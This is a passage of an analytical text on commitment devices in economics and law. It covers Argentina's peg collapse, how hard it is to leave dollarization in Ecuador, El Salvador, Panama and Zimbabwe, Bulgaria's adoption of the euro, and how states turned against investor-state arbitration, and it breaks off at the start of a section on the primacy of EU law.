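Michael Mussa, who was the IMF's chief economist until 2001, put most of the blame on the budget. The law ruled out printing money, so the government needed low debt to be able to borrow in a recession, but it added to its debt even in good years. Courts ordered it to recognize old obligations, such as unpaid pensions, which added more than 2 percent of GDP a year to the debt from 1993 to 1999 without appearing in the deficit. Provincial politicians gained votes by spending money that the federal government largely had to raise.

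The figures support this only in part. The deficit of all levels of government grew from 2.1 percent of GDP in 1998 to 6.2 percent in 2001, but higher interest payments account for a little more than half of the increase. Lenders demanded higher rates because they doubted both that Argentina would repay its debt and that the peg would hold. The recession also cut tax revenue, which must explain part of the remaining increase.

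Frenkel (2002), in *Argentina*, blames the peg itself. He points out that full-time employment began to fall relative to the population after 1992, in the middle of a boom, because an expensive peso and lower trade barriers exposed manufacturers to cheap imports. Before the collapse, unemployment had already risen from 6.3 percent in early 1991 to 14.7 percent in late 2000. Over roughly the same period, the income of the richest tenth of households rose from 24 to 38 times that of the poorest tenth. But the peg and the opening to trade came together, so it is hard to say how much damage the peg would have done alone.

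The IMF Independent Evaluation Office thinks the peg might have survived if wages had fallen more readily. But Frenkel finds that Argentine wages responded to unemployment about as much as American ones do, and that falling pay reduced spending and made debts harder to bear. If he is right, the peg required more wage flexibility than most economies have. Pigeon similarly argues that the austerity the government adopted to win credibility shrank the economy and eventually made its promise to keep the peg less believable.

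A third group, which includes the economist Guillermo Calvo, stresses shocks from abroad, above all the sudden loss of foreign lending after 1998. Argentina exported only about 9 percent of its output, so it needed an unusually large change in relative prices to earn the dollars that lenders no longer supplied. But the other large economies in the region faced much the same loss of lending and had begun to recover by 2000, so the shocks explain the timing of Argentina's crisis better than its depth.

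The remaining explanation is that the IMF supported the peg for too long. This was the central finding of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office about the IMF's role, though it held Argentina's policymakers mainly responsible. It judged the January 2001 loan defensible, but not the payments approved in May and September, because by then there was ample evidence that the strategy had failed. The money could instead have softened a devaluation and a debt restructuring. De Beaufort Wijnholds agrees that an earlier showdown would have led to a less steep collapse. This is plausible but untestable, and if the IMF had forced Argentina off a popular peg, it might well have taken the blame for the slump that followed.

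These explanations are more compatible than their proponents sometimes suggest. The peg made dollar debt so dangerous, the shocks exposed that danger, and the IMF's loans delayed the collapse. Because all four causes were present at once, this case alone cannot show how much each contributed. It does disprove the general claim that a commitment is safe once people believe in it, since lenders trusted the peg in 1997 and it was gone less than five years later.

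The case also shows how a commitment can prevent people from planning for its failure. IMF staff began to study ways to exit convertibility in 1999 but did not raise them with the Argentine government or the Executive Board, partly because they feared that a leak would start a run on the peso. The government later refused to discuss alternatives for a similar reason. In May 2001 an IMF staff member told the board that there was no contingency plan within the existing system. When convertibility ended, Duhalde's government had to decide in a few weeks who would bear the losses, and its decree on loans and deposits did lasting damage to the banks.

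## Case comparison: dollarization and currency boards that lasted or ended

Argentina's government could end its peg within days because Argentines already used pesos, and the new law only had to change what a peso was worth. Ecuador and El Salvador have no currency of their own to devalue, and Panama issues only coins. To leave the dollar, any of these governments would first have to create a new currency and persuade people to accept it, which would give people time to protect themselves.

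### What leaving the dollar involves

A state can get a new currency into circulation by paying its employees in it and requiring it for taxes. Converting bank accounts and debts is harder. The government can order banks to convert their customers' accounts, but it cannot convert the dollar notes people hold, so anyone who expects such an order will want to withdraw cash first.

Suppose people see a one in ten chance that the government will convert deposits within the month, and they expect the new currency to lose 30 percent of its value at once. Leaving $1,000 in the bank then means an expected loss of $30 that month, while withdrawing it takes only a trip to the bank. Banks have lent out most of their deposits, so they can pay only the first people in the queue, and a central bank that cannot print dollars can do little to help the banks. The government would therefore have to freeze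 deposits before announcing the conversion, and a rumor of a freeze could start a run.

Converting debts creates other losers. If the law converts deposits but leaves loans in dollars, borrowers who earn the new currency may be unable to repay. If it converts both at the same rate, the banks' domestic books balance, but debts under foreign law stay in dollars and become harder to repay when the new currency loses value, as happened in Argentina.

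*Full Dollarization* (Berg and Borensztein 2000), written for the IMF, concludes that dollarization is much harder to reverse than a currency board and that its largest claimed benefits depend on that difficulty. In September 1992, fear of devaluation forced governments to abandon their currency pegs. In a dollarized country, the same fear harms a government that prepares to leave, so it can help keep dollarization in place.

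But people only run on the banks if they expect the new money to lose value. The Dominican Republic replaced the dollar with its own peso in 1947 and kept the official rate at one to one for decades. In *Dollarization as an Effective Commitment Device with Time-Inconsistency Disease and Institutional Anomie*, Ocampo (2025) cites this case as evidence that a government with sound finances can leave easily. If he is right, dollarization is hardest to leave for governments that people distrust, which also have the most credibility to gain from it.

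### Three countries on the dollar

Panama has used the dollar since 1904, the year after it separated from Colombia with American support. Its nominal currency, the balboa, is worth one dollar. President Arnulfo Arias issued paper balboas in October 1941, but opponents overthrew him within days and the new government withdrew the notes. Arias had many other enemies, so the coup is weak evidence of how Panamanians felt about the notes.

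Ecuador adopted the dollar in desperation. Its currency, the sucre, lost two thirds of its dollar value in 1999, and the government froze bank deposits. On 9 January 2000, President Jamil Mahuad announced that Ecuador would exchange sucres for dollars at 25,000 to one. He fell from power 13 days later, after the armed forces withdrew their support, but his successor kept the plan. Many Ecuadorians had already moved their savings into dollars, so the state was partly giving up a currency they had abandoned.

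El Salvador had no such crisis when it adopted the dollar on 1 January 2001. Its exchange rate had been steady for years and inflation was about 2 percent. Its conservative government hoped for lower interest rates and may also have wanted to restrain a future left-wing government, a motive Obstfeld suggested for France's entry into the European Monetary System. The left governed El Salvador from 2009 to 2019 and kept the dollar.

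| | Panama | Ecuador | El Salvador |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation before | No comparable record | 36% a year, 1980–1999 | About 2% in 2000 |
| Inflation since | Usually low | 4.8% a year on average | Usually low |
| Growth since 2000 | Among the region's fastest before 2020 | 1.25% a year per person | About 2% a year in total before 2020 |
| Public debt | Several debt crises | Defaults in 2008 and 2020 | Above 80% of GDP by 2024 |

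The Ecuadorian averages on inflation and growth come from Ocampo, who favors dollarization. The fall in inflation is large enough to be convincing, although inflation did not reach single digits until late 2002. Ecuadorian goods had become very cheap at 25,000 sucres to the dollar, so prices rose until they caught up. The growth figures are less persuasive. Output per person did not grow between 1980 and 1999, but those were bad decades for most of Latin America, and the price of oil, Ecuador's main export, rose sharply in the 2000s.

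Dollarization should lower interest rates because lenders no longer fear a devaluation, though they may still fear default. Berg and Borensztein separated the two risks for Argentina in 1997 and 1998. Investors wanted about 2.5 percentage points extra to hold Argentine bonds in pesos instead of dollars, and 3.3 points extra to hold the government's dollar bonds instead of American ones. Dollarization would have removed the 2.5 points, but a government that already borrowed in dollars was not paying them. Panama's borrowing costs have continued to rise and fall with investors' mood about developing countries. In El Salvador, rates on bank loans roughly halved within two years, but the US Federal Reserve cut its own rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent in 2001, which probably explains much of the drop.

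Adopting the dollar did not solve the three countries' public debt problems, just as the peg had not solved Argentina's. Ecuador defaulted on some of its foreign bonds in 2008, after years of high oil revenues, because its president considered the debt illegitimate.

These countries also give up the chance to devalue in a slump. Paredes (2017), in *Ecuador*, argues for leaving the dollar for this reason. When the world financial crisis cut Ecuador's export earnings, the country's monetary base (cash and bank reserves) shrank by $844 million between December 2008 and May 2009, and the job market worsened. Paredes thinks exit came to seem impossible partly because economists and the media discredited every alternative, as they had in Argentina. This may be true, but depositors who fear losing 30 percent of their savings have reason to withdraw them whatever economists say.

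### Ecuador's second kind of dollar

Rafael Correa had criticized dollarization in print before he became Ecuador's president in 2007. Hanke (2026) writes in *Ecuador's president tried to kill the dollar* that Correa knew an open attempt to leave would cause bank runs and might lead to his impeachment, so he promised voters that the dollar would stay. Hanke, a longtime advocate of dollarization, describes much of Correa's economic policy, including tariffs and a tax on money leaving the country, as an attempt to undermine it. The clearest example is the central bank's lending to the state, which the 2000 rules had prohibited.

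Erraez and Reynaud (2022), in *Central Bank Balance Sheet Expansion in a Dollarized Economy*, explain how a central bank can create money without a currency of its own. In their example, the central bank holds 75 in foreign reserves and owes 70 to the banks and public bodies that keep accounts with it, so reserves cover 107 percent of its debts. It then credits 20 to the accounts of state-owned banks and 30 to the finance ministry in return for their IOUs. It now owes 120 but still has 75 in reserves, so reserves cover only 63 percent of its debts.

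The new balances work like dollars inside Ecuador. The ministry can pay a builder with them, and the balance of the builder's bank at the central bank grows. But foreigners won't accept them, so the central bank has to use its reserves when somebody spends the money on imports. In the example, the ministry, firms and households together import 50. This leaves the central bank with reserves of 25 against debts of 70, a cover of about 36 percent.

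In Ecuador, the central bank began lending to the government in 2009 through state-owned banks. A 2014 law let it lend directly to the finance ministry, which owed it close to $7 billion by May 2017. The central bank's financing of the government peaked at 10 percent of GDP. Reserve cover was around 100 percent until the middle of the decade, then fell to nearly 30 percent. Erraez and Reynaud calculate that if Ecuador had received no new foreign loans after January 2014, its reserves would have run out in nine months. They add that depositors might have run on the banks well before that, much as investors attack a currency in Krugman's 1979 model, even though Ecuador no longer had a currency of its own.

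Prices showed no sign of the evasion. Inflation averaged 3.8 percent a year under Correa, and people had no exchange rate between the two kinds of dollar to check. Herrendorf's argument that anybody can see whether a government is keeping a peg doesn't apply to this kind of evasion, which showed up mainly in the central bank's accounts. It is a good example of quiet exit because every price in the country was still in US dollars.

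The central bank's electronic money was easier for the public to refuse. From 2014, Ecuadorians could pay by mobile phone with balances issued by the central bank. The government presented this as a service for people without bank accounts. Hanke points out that the government could also have paid its own bills with balances not fully backed by dollars. It is unclear whether Correa planned to do so. Few people used the system, and his successor's government closed it.

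The dollar remained an election issue. In the 2021 campaign, according to Reason magazine, Correa's ally Andrés Arauz proposed spending $8 billion of the central bank's reserves, which also backed commercial banks' deposits. Arauz lost, and in May 2021 a new law banned the central bank from lending to the state. The law requires reserves to cover all the central bank's deposits by 2035. The state's repayments are heaviest in 2025 and 2026.

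Ecuador's economic position had improved by late 2026. *El FMI cierra con Ecuador la sexta revisión del acuerdo* (Europa Press, 2026) reported that the IMF completed the sixth review of its loan programme in November and released another $377 million, bringing the total to about $4 billion. Inflation was low, reserves were at a record high and the government could again borrow on international markets. The central bank expected growth of 2.7 percent for the year, according to *Ecuador Growth Forecast Raised to 2.7% as Trade and Mining Lead* (Lopez, 2026). Hanke puts public approval of dollarization at roughly 90 percent. But Ecuador still needs a $5 billion IMF programme after 26 years of using the dollar, which shows that the dollar alone has not brought budget discipline.

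### Bitcoin in El Salvador

El Salvador tried to add a second money openly. From 7 September 2021, President Nayib Bukele's government made bitcoin, a digital currency that no state issues, legal tender alongside the dollar. Businesses had to accept it unless they lacked the technology, and anyone who downloaded the government's payment app received $30 in bitcoin. Economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households a few months later. Most people who had downloaded the app stopped using it after spending the $30, and only about a fifth of firms accepted bitcoin.

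This was at most a partial exit, because prices and accounts stayed in dollars and the government can print neither bitcoin nor dollars. It is more useful as a test of whether a law can make people adopt a second currency. The law mostly failed to do so, even with a cash reward. A government that paid wages in its new money and required people to pay taxes in it would probably do better. However, bitcoin's value swings widely, which gave people a good reason to avoid it that might not apply to other currencies.

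El Salvador retreated from its bitcoin policy when it needed a loan. In December 2024 it agreed with IMF staff on a $1.4 billion programme that required it to limit the policy. In January 2025 the legislature made accepting bitcoin voluntary and ended tax payments in bitcoin, and the IMF's board approved the loan the next month. The government kept its bitcoin and continued to announce purchases. The IMF was mainly concerned about financial risk rather than the dollar's status, but the loan gave it influence over a government that had borrowed heavily despite dollarization. In September 2026, *Noboa Locks Ecuador Into the Dollar as Argentina Weighs Currency Competition* (Mason, 2026) still listed El Salvador with Ecuador and Panama as fully dollarized.

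### Panama's banks in 1988

The country that issues a currency can also use another country's dependence on that currency for purposes unrelated to inflation. In February 1988, US prosecutors announced drug charges against General Manuel Noriega, who controlled Panama's government. When President Eric Arturo Delvalle tried to dismiss Noriega, the National Assembly removed Delvalle. The United States continued to recognize Delvalle and blocked the Panamanian government's accounts in American banks. It also withheld payments for the Panama Canal and later banned Americans from paying the Noriega government.

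Panama had no central bank to supply cash. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and in early March the authorities closed the banks, which stayed wholly or partly shut for about two months. The government paid its workers partly with small-denomination checks, which people used as money. Output fell by more than a tenth that year.

Noriega stayed in power until American troops invaded in December 1989, so the sanctions did great damage without achieving their aim. Panama kept the dollar afterwards. The episode complicates the idea that a foreign central bank hardly enforces anything. The Federal Reserve had never policed Panama's economic policy, but the US government could cut off much of Panama's money without its consent. A country that adopts a foreign currency to control its own politicians also accepts this risk, and it cannot stop the foreign government from using that power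 for other purposes.

### Zimbabwe's return to its own currency

Zimbabwe gave up its currency in 2009, after inflation reached billions of percent, and let people use the US dollar and other foreign money. Bank deposits grew from $1.3 billion at the end of that year to $5.1 billion in 2015. The government then ran large deficits and borrowed from the central bank, which credited banks with balances it called dollars but could not fully redeem. Ecuador used the same technique, but Zimbabwe took it much further. From November 2016 Zimbabwe also issued "bond notes", officially worth one US dollar each. The notes and the bank balances soon sold on the street for less than real dollars.

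In February 2019 Zimbabwe's government gave up its currency's official parity with the US dollar and let the currency trade, at first at 2.5 to the dollar. It converted existing bank balances and most domestic debts into the local currency at one to one. A saver whose account showed $1,000 now had the equivalent of $400, and soon much less. In June the government banned foreign currency for most domestic payments. Annual inflation passed 800 percent in July 2020.

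By then, the threat of a bank run was a weak deterrent to the government because real dollars were already scarce and banks had limited withdrawals for years. This quiet exit from dollarization had done most of the damage before the open exit, so the final step hurt the government less than it would have in 2015. Ocampo concludes instead that governments that do not answer to voters can reverse dollarization even when doing so is very damaging. Both explanations fit, and one country's experience is not enough to choose between them.

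Zimbabwe's return to its own currency was incomplete. The government allowed payments in dollars again in March 2020 and later extended that permission until 2030. In April 2024 it replaced the local currency with the ZiG, which gold and foreign reserves are supposed to back. That September the central bank cut the ZiG's official value by 43 percent, and the rate then held fairly steady through 2025. The government had reversed dollarization in law, but it could not make people trust the new money, and they still made most payments in dollars well into 2025.

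### Bulgaria leaves by joining

Bulgaria ended its currency board without a bank run because savers did not expect to lose money by leaving it in the bank. Since 1999, the law had fixed the lev to the euro at the rate implied by the original peg to the Deutsche mark, 1.95583 redenominated leva per euro. When the euro replaced the lev on 1 January 2026, the conversion used exactly that rate, so a saver with 1,955.83 leva received €1,000.

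Estonia and Lithuania had also ended their currency boards by adopting the euro, in 2011 and 2015. Like Bulgaria, they needed the consent of other governments. *Dollarization* (Altig 2002) reports that the president of the European Central Bank (ECB) warned in 2001 that countries adopting the euro outside the treaty process "would not be welcome". Bulgaria planned to enter ERM II, the exchange-rate mechanism that precedes euro membership, in 2009, but its deficit was too large. It entered in July 2020, and in 2024 it failed the inflation test for adopting the euro.

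In exchange for this long wait, Bulgaria gained a seat for its central bank governor on the ECB's Governing Council, which sets interest rates for the whole euro area. Ecuador has no such role in setting US interest rates. Bundesbank's *Bulgaria introduces the euro* (2026) gives Bulgaria's weighted capital share as about 1.2 percent, which helps determine how much of the profits from monetary policy it receives. The United States has no arrangement to share its profits from issuing dollars with Ecuador, Panama or the others. The euro is also harder to leave than the currency board was, since the EU treaties contain no procedure for giving it up while staying in the union.

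Bulgarians were divided about adopting the euro. Opponents collected 470,973 valid signatures for a referendum on keeping the lev as the only official currency until 2043. Parliament refused in July 2023, and the majority argued that Bulgaria had already settled the matter in its EU accession treaty, which parliament had ratified by 231 votes to 1 in 2005 and which obliged the country to join the monetary union eventually. In May 2025, 50 percent of Bulgarians opposed the euro and 43 percent favored it. A poll for the finance ministry that autumn found 51 percent in favor and 44 percent against, according to *Bulgaria in the Eurozone* (2025), a timeline by the national news agency BTA. Some opponents may simply have liked the old commitment. Five months after Bulgaria adopted the euro, Central Banking's *Bulgarian lessons from entering the eurozone* (2026) called the membership "uneasy" and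 noted that the lev had been popular as an anchor of stability.

### How much a few countries can tell

Erraez and Reynaud list only seven countries that use the US dollar as legal tender and three that use the euro without belonging to the euro area (Kosovo, Montenegro and San Marino). Of these, only Panama, Ecuador and El Salvador have more than two million people. The known reversals are also unusual. According to a VoxEU article, Liberia had long relied on the dollar but created its own currency during years of civil war, and its experience is a poor guide for other countries.

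The countries that dollarized mostly had little to give up. Panama was a new state with close ties to the United States, El Salvador had already kept its exchange rate steady for years, and Ecuadorians were abandoning the sucre on their own. Argentina considered dollarizing in 1999 but decided against it, so nobody knows whether dollarization would have lasted there. This selection effect makes dollarization look more beneficial and durable than it might be in a country that valued its own currency.

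Ocampo suggests that the level of democracy explains much of why dollarization survived in Ecuador and El Salvador but not in Zimbabwe. Three countries are too few to test this, since they also differed in how much their governments borrowed and how far their central banks had replaced actual dollars with promises to pay them. El Salvador may eventually provide better evidence, because its legislature abolished limits on presidential re-election in 2025, leaving a dollarized government with fewer domestic restraints.

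## Treaties and awards: how states turned against investor-state arbitration

Argentina's emergency law of January 2002 ended the country's currency peg and broke promises to foreign companies. Governments that abandon a peg don't usually face a tribunal, but treaties allowed these companies to sue Argentina abroad. By 2016, investors had brought almost 60 cases against it, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Is Argentina Looking for Reconciliation with ISDS* (2016).

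### How the commitment works

In a bilateral investment treaty, each government usually promises to give investors from the other country "fair and equitable treatment" and to compensate them for any property it takes. Investor-state arbitration lets an investor enforce these promises before an international tribunal, without going through the host country's courts or asking its own government for help.

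Arbitration normally requires both sides to agree. In most of the older treaties, each government agrees in advance to arbitrate with any investor from the other country, and an investor accepts this standing offer by filing a claim. The government therefore can't refuse when a dispute arises, even if the investor is a company that did not exist when the government signed the treaty.

Many claims go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that gained its 159th member state in 2026. Each case has its own tribunal, normally of three arbitrators, with each side choosing one. A member state can be sued there only if it has also consented in writing, in a treaty, a contract or a domestic law (ICSID 2026).

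The losing side cannot appeal, even if the tribunal got the law wrong. It can ask a separate committee to annul the award, but only if the tribunal was improperly formed, clearly exceeded its powers, was corrupt, seriously violated a basic rule of procedure or failed to give reasons.

If the state still doesn't pay, the investor can take the award to the courts of any ICSID member, which must treat it like a final judgment of their own. But those courts apply their usual rules on state immunity, which tend to protect embassies and central bank reserves. Enforcement therefore works best against a state with commercial property abroad. Venezuela owned an American oil refiner, Citgo, and a US court ordered the sale of shares in Citgo's parent company to pay a Canadian mining company and other creditors.

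### One crisis, several verdicts

CMS Gas Transmission, an American company, owned almost 30 percent of an Argentine gas transporter. The transporter's licence let it calculate its charges in dollars and adjust them every six months in line with American producer prices. The emergency law ended the adjustments and converted the charges into pesos at one peso to the dollar. The peso then fell, and by the end of 2002 a charge that had been worth a dollar brought in only about 29 cents.

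Argentina argued that it had acted out of necessity. Article XI of its investment treaty with the United States allowed measures necessary to maintain public order or protect essential security interests. General international law also recognizes necessity, but on stricter terms. Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and the state must not have contributed to the emergency.

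The CMS tribunal rejected the defence in 2005 and awarded the company $133.2 million. *CMS v. Argentina* (2011), a case summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, sets out the tribunal's reasons. The tribunal was not convinced that Argentina had no other way to respond, and it blamed the crisis partly on Argentine policies since the 1980s. It also thought that an investment treaty is meant to protect investors in hard times, so only a crisis close to total collapse could override it.

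A year later, another tribunal accepted the defence in a claim by LG&E, an American investor in Argentine gas distributors, about the same law under the same treaty. In the decision, published by ICSID, the arbitrators cited the deaths in the riots, the fall in bank deposits and the near collapse of the health system. They thought Argentina's response was necessary even though several others were possible. They also found that the investors had not proved that Argentina helped cause the crisis.

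The third claimant, Continental Casualty, owned an Argentine insurer that had moved most of its investments into dollar assets to guard against devaluation. The insurer kept those assets in Argentina, where the government converted them into pesos. IISD's *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2011) reports that this tribunal borrowed a test from world trade law that asks whether the state had a reasonable alternative. The tribunal excused every measure it tested except a restructuring of treasury bills in 2004, when the emergency was passing.

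| | CMS (2005) | LG&E (2006) | Continental Casualty (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crisis | Severe, but not total collapse | Threatened the state's survival | Serious enough, since a state need not wait for total collapse |
| Meaning of "necessary" | The only means available | A legitimate response, even if others existed | No reasonable alternative |
| Result | $133.2 million | Damages only for the periods before and after the emergency | $2.8 million of about $46 million claimed |

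Reinisch (2006), in *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration*, asks whether the split between the first two decisions was necessary. The change of arbitrators cannot fully explain the split, because Judge Francisco Rezek sat on both tribunals. Differences over the law, rather than the facts, seem to have been the main cause. The CMS tribunal read the strict conditions of general international law into Article XI, while the Continental tribunal applied a separate, looser test under the article.

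The committee that reviewed the CMS award in 2007 thought the tribunal had made two manifest errors of law about Article XI that could have changed the outcome. It said an appeal court would have had to reconsider the decision, but the committee only had the power to annul. It struck out a separate finding because the tribunal had not explained it, but Argentina still owed the $133.2 million. In 2010, other committees annulled the awards to two more American energy companies, Sempra and Enron, over similar findings on necessity. Mondaq's *The recent annulments of two ICSID arbitral awards in Sempra* reports that the three committees each took a different approach to the same kind of reasoning.

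Argentina's emergency was plain to see, but Article XI did not define which responses it allowed or who should bear the losses. The LG&E tribunal came closest to the contingent rule that historians describe for the gold standard. It set the dates of the emergency itself, from the freeze on bank withdrawals on 1 December 2001 to the election of President Néstor Kirchner on 26 April 2003, because Argentina kept extending its own declaration. Investors had to bear their losses in that period. From the next day, Argentina had to restore the old charges or pay compensation.

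### Years without payment

In a quiet exit, Argentina stayed in ICSID and kept its treaty with the United States but did not pay CMS after the committee's ruling. It maintained that investors who won awards had to apply for payment through its own courts, as holders of domestic judgments do, and the investors refused. The economist Arturo Porzecanski (2015) describes Argentina as generally unwilling to settle out of court or honor awards.

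The investors then asked the US government for help. American law denies trade preferences to any developing country that does not act in good faith in recognizing or enforcing awards to Americans. In *Proclamation 8788*, Obama (2012) suspended Argentina's preferences on this ground, and the USTR, the president's trade office, urged Argentina to pay two outstanding awards. The United States had never used the rule before, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Using Trade Remedies to Enforce Arbitration Awards*.

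The suspension raised tariffs on Argentine goods by about $18 million a year, while Argentina owed American companies about $300 million. At that rate, the tariffs would have taken more than sixteen years to exceed the debt, even without interest. Argentina had more to lose at the World Bank. It was seeking $3 billion in loans there when it settled five awards in October 2013, according to MercoPress' *Argentina pays 500m dollars and settles pending disputes with private companies* (2013). The loans probably mattered more than the tariffs, but the government also wanted to regain access to other lenders, and nobody can separate these motives.

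The five claims came to $677 million with interest, according to Business Recorder's *Argentina to pay $500 million to resolve disputes with foreign firms* (2013). Under the Ministerio de Economía y Finanzas Públicas' *Resolución Nº 598/2013* (2013), for every $100 claimed, the companies as a group accepted Argentine bonds with a face value of at most $75 and had to put at least $10 into new Argentine government debt. CMS's award by then belonged to a company called Blue Ridge Investments.

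Like the third party in Schelling's house sale, the award holders were open to a deal. Eight years after the CMS award, Argentina got them to accept less than it owed. It made further payments in dollar bonds in 2016, under a more business-friendly president, Mauricio Macri (Reuters, in Fortune, 2016). The United States did not restore the trade preferences until 2018, according to Global Trade Alert's *Suspension of Argentina's GSP benefits* (2012).

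Euromoney's *Argentina settles majority of claims filed with Icsid* reported that, of 36 ICSID cases claiming $17 billion in total, the parties had settled or suspended at least 17 after direct talks. For the companies in those talks, the right to sue may have been most useful as a bargaining tool.

### Leaving ICSID

Only four countries had left ICSID by the end of 2024: Bolivia, which gave notice in 2007, Ecuador (2009), Venezuela (2012) and Honduras (2024). A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice and does not stop cases that investors have already filed. According to White & Case's *Honduras ICSID Denunciation and Implications for Foreign Investors*, investors who have not filed before the withdrawal takes effect may lose access to ICSID arbitration, though they can sometimes use other arbitration rules. The country's investment treaties stay in force.

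Ecuador still had obligations after leaving ICSID. The oil company Occidental had sued it in 2006 and won about $1.8 billion in 2012, more than two years after the exit took effect. An annulment committee cut the award to about $1 billion, and Ecuador agreed in 2016 to pay $980 million.

Honduras left the ICSID Convention under President Xiomara Castro. Investors had filed nine ICSID cases against the country since Castro took office in January 2022, according to HSF Kramer's *Honduras Denounces the ICSID Convention* (2024). Honduras Próspera, the developer of a semi-autonomous city, claimed $10.8 billion after the state repealed the law that allowed such cities. ICSID (2024) announced that the withdrawal would take effect on 25 August 2024.

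Castro's successor, Nasry Asfura, had promised to rejoin and signed the convention again on 6 March 2026. Membership resumed on 16 August, nearly two years after it had ended. The government hopes rejoining will attract investment in infrastructure and energy. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports objections from civil society and Indigenous groups, who think the system favors foreign capital over local people's rights. The Próspera claim, which had done most to prompt the exit, was still open, so leaving had given Honduras little protection against it.

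Ecuador had rejoined ICSID in 2021, also after a conservative replaced a left-wing movement in power. But its 2008 constitution bars the state from submitting to international arbitration in contractual and commercial disputes with private foreigners. In an April 2024 referendum, about 65 percent of voters rejected a proposal to allow it. Ecuador therefore belongs to ICSID but has trouble giving the consent that would make membership useful to new investors. Voters did more to limit the commitment than the withdrawal had, because a new president could reverse the withdrawal without changing the constitution.

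### Ending treaties

A government can prevent future claims more fully by ending the treaties in which it consented to arbitration. South Africa began to do this in 2012, after Italian mining investors challenged its policy of expanding Black ownership. It later passed a law that sends most foreign investors to domestic courts. Indonesia announced in 2014 that it would let its treaties lapse. Starting in 2016, India sent notices to 58 countries, after losing one case and facing several large claims over taxes. In 2017, 17 of India's terminations took effect and Ecuador gave notice on 16 treaties, according to Third World Network (2018). That year, for the first time, more investment treaties ended (22) than were signed (18).

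A survival clause can protect existing investments for up to 25 years after a state terminates or withdraws from a treaty. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty, a multilateral treaty that protects energy investors, on 1 January 2016, but the treaty's 20-year survival clause applies to Italy until 2036. Later in January 2016, Italy refused to let Rockhopper, a British oil company, produce oil from a field off the Adriatic coast because a new law banned drilling close to shore. Rockhopper sued in 2017 and won about €190 million plus interest in 2022. A committee annulled the award in June 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, not because Italy had left the treaty.

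Other governments left the Energy Charter Treaty because they feared it would make climate policy too expensive. France, Germany and Poland withdrew in December 2023, the United Kingdom in April 2025 and the European Union in June 2025. The remaining members approved a revised version in December 2024 that lets countries exclude fossil fuels, but several large members had already left. Investors brought three new cases under the old treaty in 2025, including one by an investor from an EU country against another EU country.

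Two governments that end a treaty together can cancel its survival clause. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, reports in *The reform of international investment agreements* (2025) that among treaties that ended without a replacement, 52 percent ended by agreement and 43 percent because one side withdrew. Almost all the agreed endings were between rich countries, many of them EU members, and 94 percent of agreed endings with available records cancelled the survival clause. When one side withdrew or a treaty expired, a developing country was nearly always involved. Developing countries, which investors tended to trust least when the treaties were signed, have therefore usually had to leave with the survival clause still in force.

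### Rewriting and reinterpreting

Governments can also keep a treaty and tell arbitrators how to read it. In 2001, the United States, Canada and Mexico issued a binding interpretation of fair and equitable treatment under their trade agreement, after arbitrators in early cases had read it more broadly than the three governments liked. This is quick and needs no new treaty, but it requires the other government's consent. When Ecuador asked the United States to agree on the meaning of a clause in their treaty, the United States did not reply. Ecuador took the dispute to arbitration and lost in 2012. Among treaties with investor-state arbitration, only 5 percent of those signed before 2010 provide for binding joint interpretations, compared with 49 percent of those signed from 2020 to 2024.

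States can also rewrite treaties to promise investors much less. About half of recent treaties that protect investors either omit fair and equitable treatment or replace it with a closed list of duties. Three quarters contain an exception for measures that a government takes in good faith for the public interest. These changes weaken the commitment but probably make it easier to keep.

India and Indonesia both ended old treaties and then signed more restrictive ones. Indonesia's 2022 treaty with Switzerland places some obligations on investors. In 2025 Indonesia finished negotiating an agreement with the EU that protects investors but does not let them sue. These governments still wanted to make promises to foreign investors, but with more control over who could enforce them.

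### Why governments turn against the treaties

Lauge Poulsen and Emma Aisbett found in 2013 that developing countries mostly kept signing investment treaties until they faced a claim themselves, even when other countries had already lost large cases. After their first claim, they signed far fewer. Many governments seem to have noticed the drawbacks only when somebody sued them, which fits poorly with theories in which a government weighs the benefits and drawbacks before tying its hands.

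Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson later found that states were more likely to renegotiate their treaties after investors brought claims against them. In 2019, they and Tomer Broude found that facing claims also led states to keep more room to regulate in the treaties they renegotiated.

These studies fit the histories of India, Indonesia and South Africa, but governments are not sued at random. A government that changes policy sharply is more likely to be sued and may also have its own reasons to dislike the treaties. Castro's government opposed the charter cities before Próspera sued, so the claim cannot fully explain its exit. Poulsen and Aisbett's finding is harder to explain this way, because governments that understood the risk should also have reacted to other countries' losses.

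### Reform or exit

Defenders of the system argue that most governments are repairing it rather than leaving. The 2025 figures in UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) support them. Countries signed 44 investment agreements that year and ended nine, three of which they replaced. Only three of the nine ended because one side withdrew. At least 2,661 agreements remained in force, and in the past five years more than 80 countries have begun to reform old treaties or adopt newer kinds. States have won 38 percent of concluded cases, while investors have won money in 29 percent.

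Critics want states to leave investor-state arbitration completely. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *Ending Investor State Dispute Settlement mechanisms* (2026) argues that the threat of claims deters poorer countries from regulating, and that fossil fuel and mining companies alone have won more than $100 billion.

Comparing 44 signatures with nine endings overstates how committed states still are to letting investors sue them. Of the treaties signed since 2021, 42 percent leave disputes to the two governments and give investors no right to sue, and many deal mainly with paperwork and cooperation. Governments also now rarely replace the treaties they end. Between 2015 and 2024, they replaced only 41 and ended 338 without a replacement. By the end of 2025, they had ended at least 600 in all.

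The reforms also leave most existing promises unchanged, because governments usually add new agreements alongside old ones. About 85 percent of the treaties in force date from 2010 or earlier. Investors filed 56 known cases in 2025, bringing the total to 1,463, and about nine in ten of the new cases relied on treaties signed before 2010.

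## Court rulings: national constitutional courts and the primacy of EU law

People who rely on European Union law can usually go to a court at home, because judges in each member state apply it, even against their own government. An investor with an unpaid award under an investment treaty, by contrast, may have to search abroad for state property to seize. Enforcement through national courts makes EU law harder to ignore than an investment treaty, but it also lets a country's highest judges obstruct that law.

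### How EU law came to bind

Primacy is the rule that EU law prevails over conflicting national law. JURIST's *EU launches infringement procedure against Slovakia constitutional reform* explains that it comes from rulings of the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg, including *Costa v ENEL* (1964). The treaties do not state the rule.

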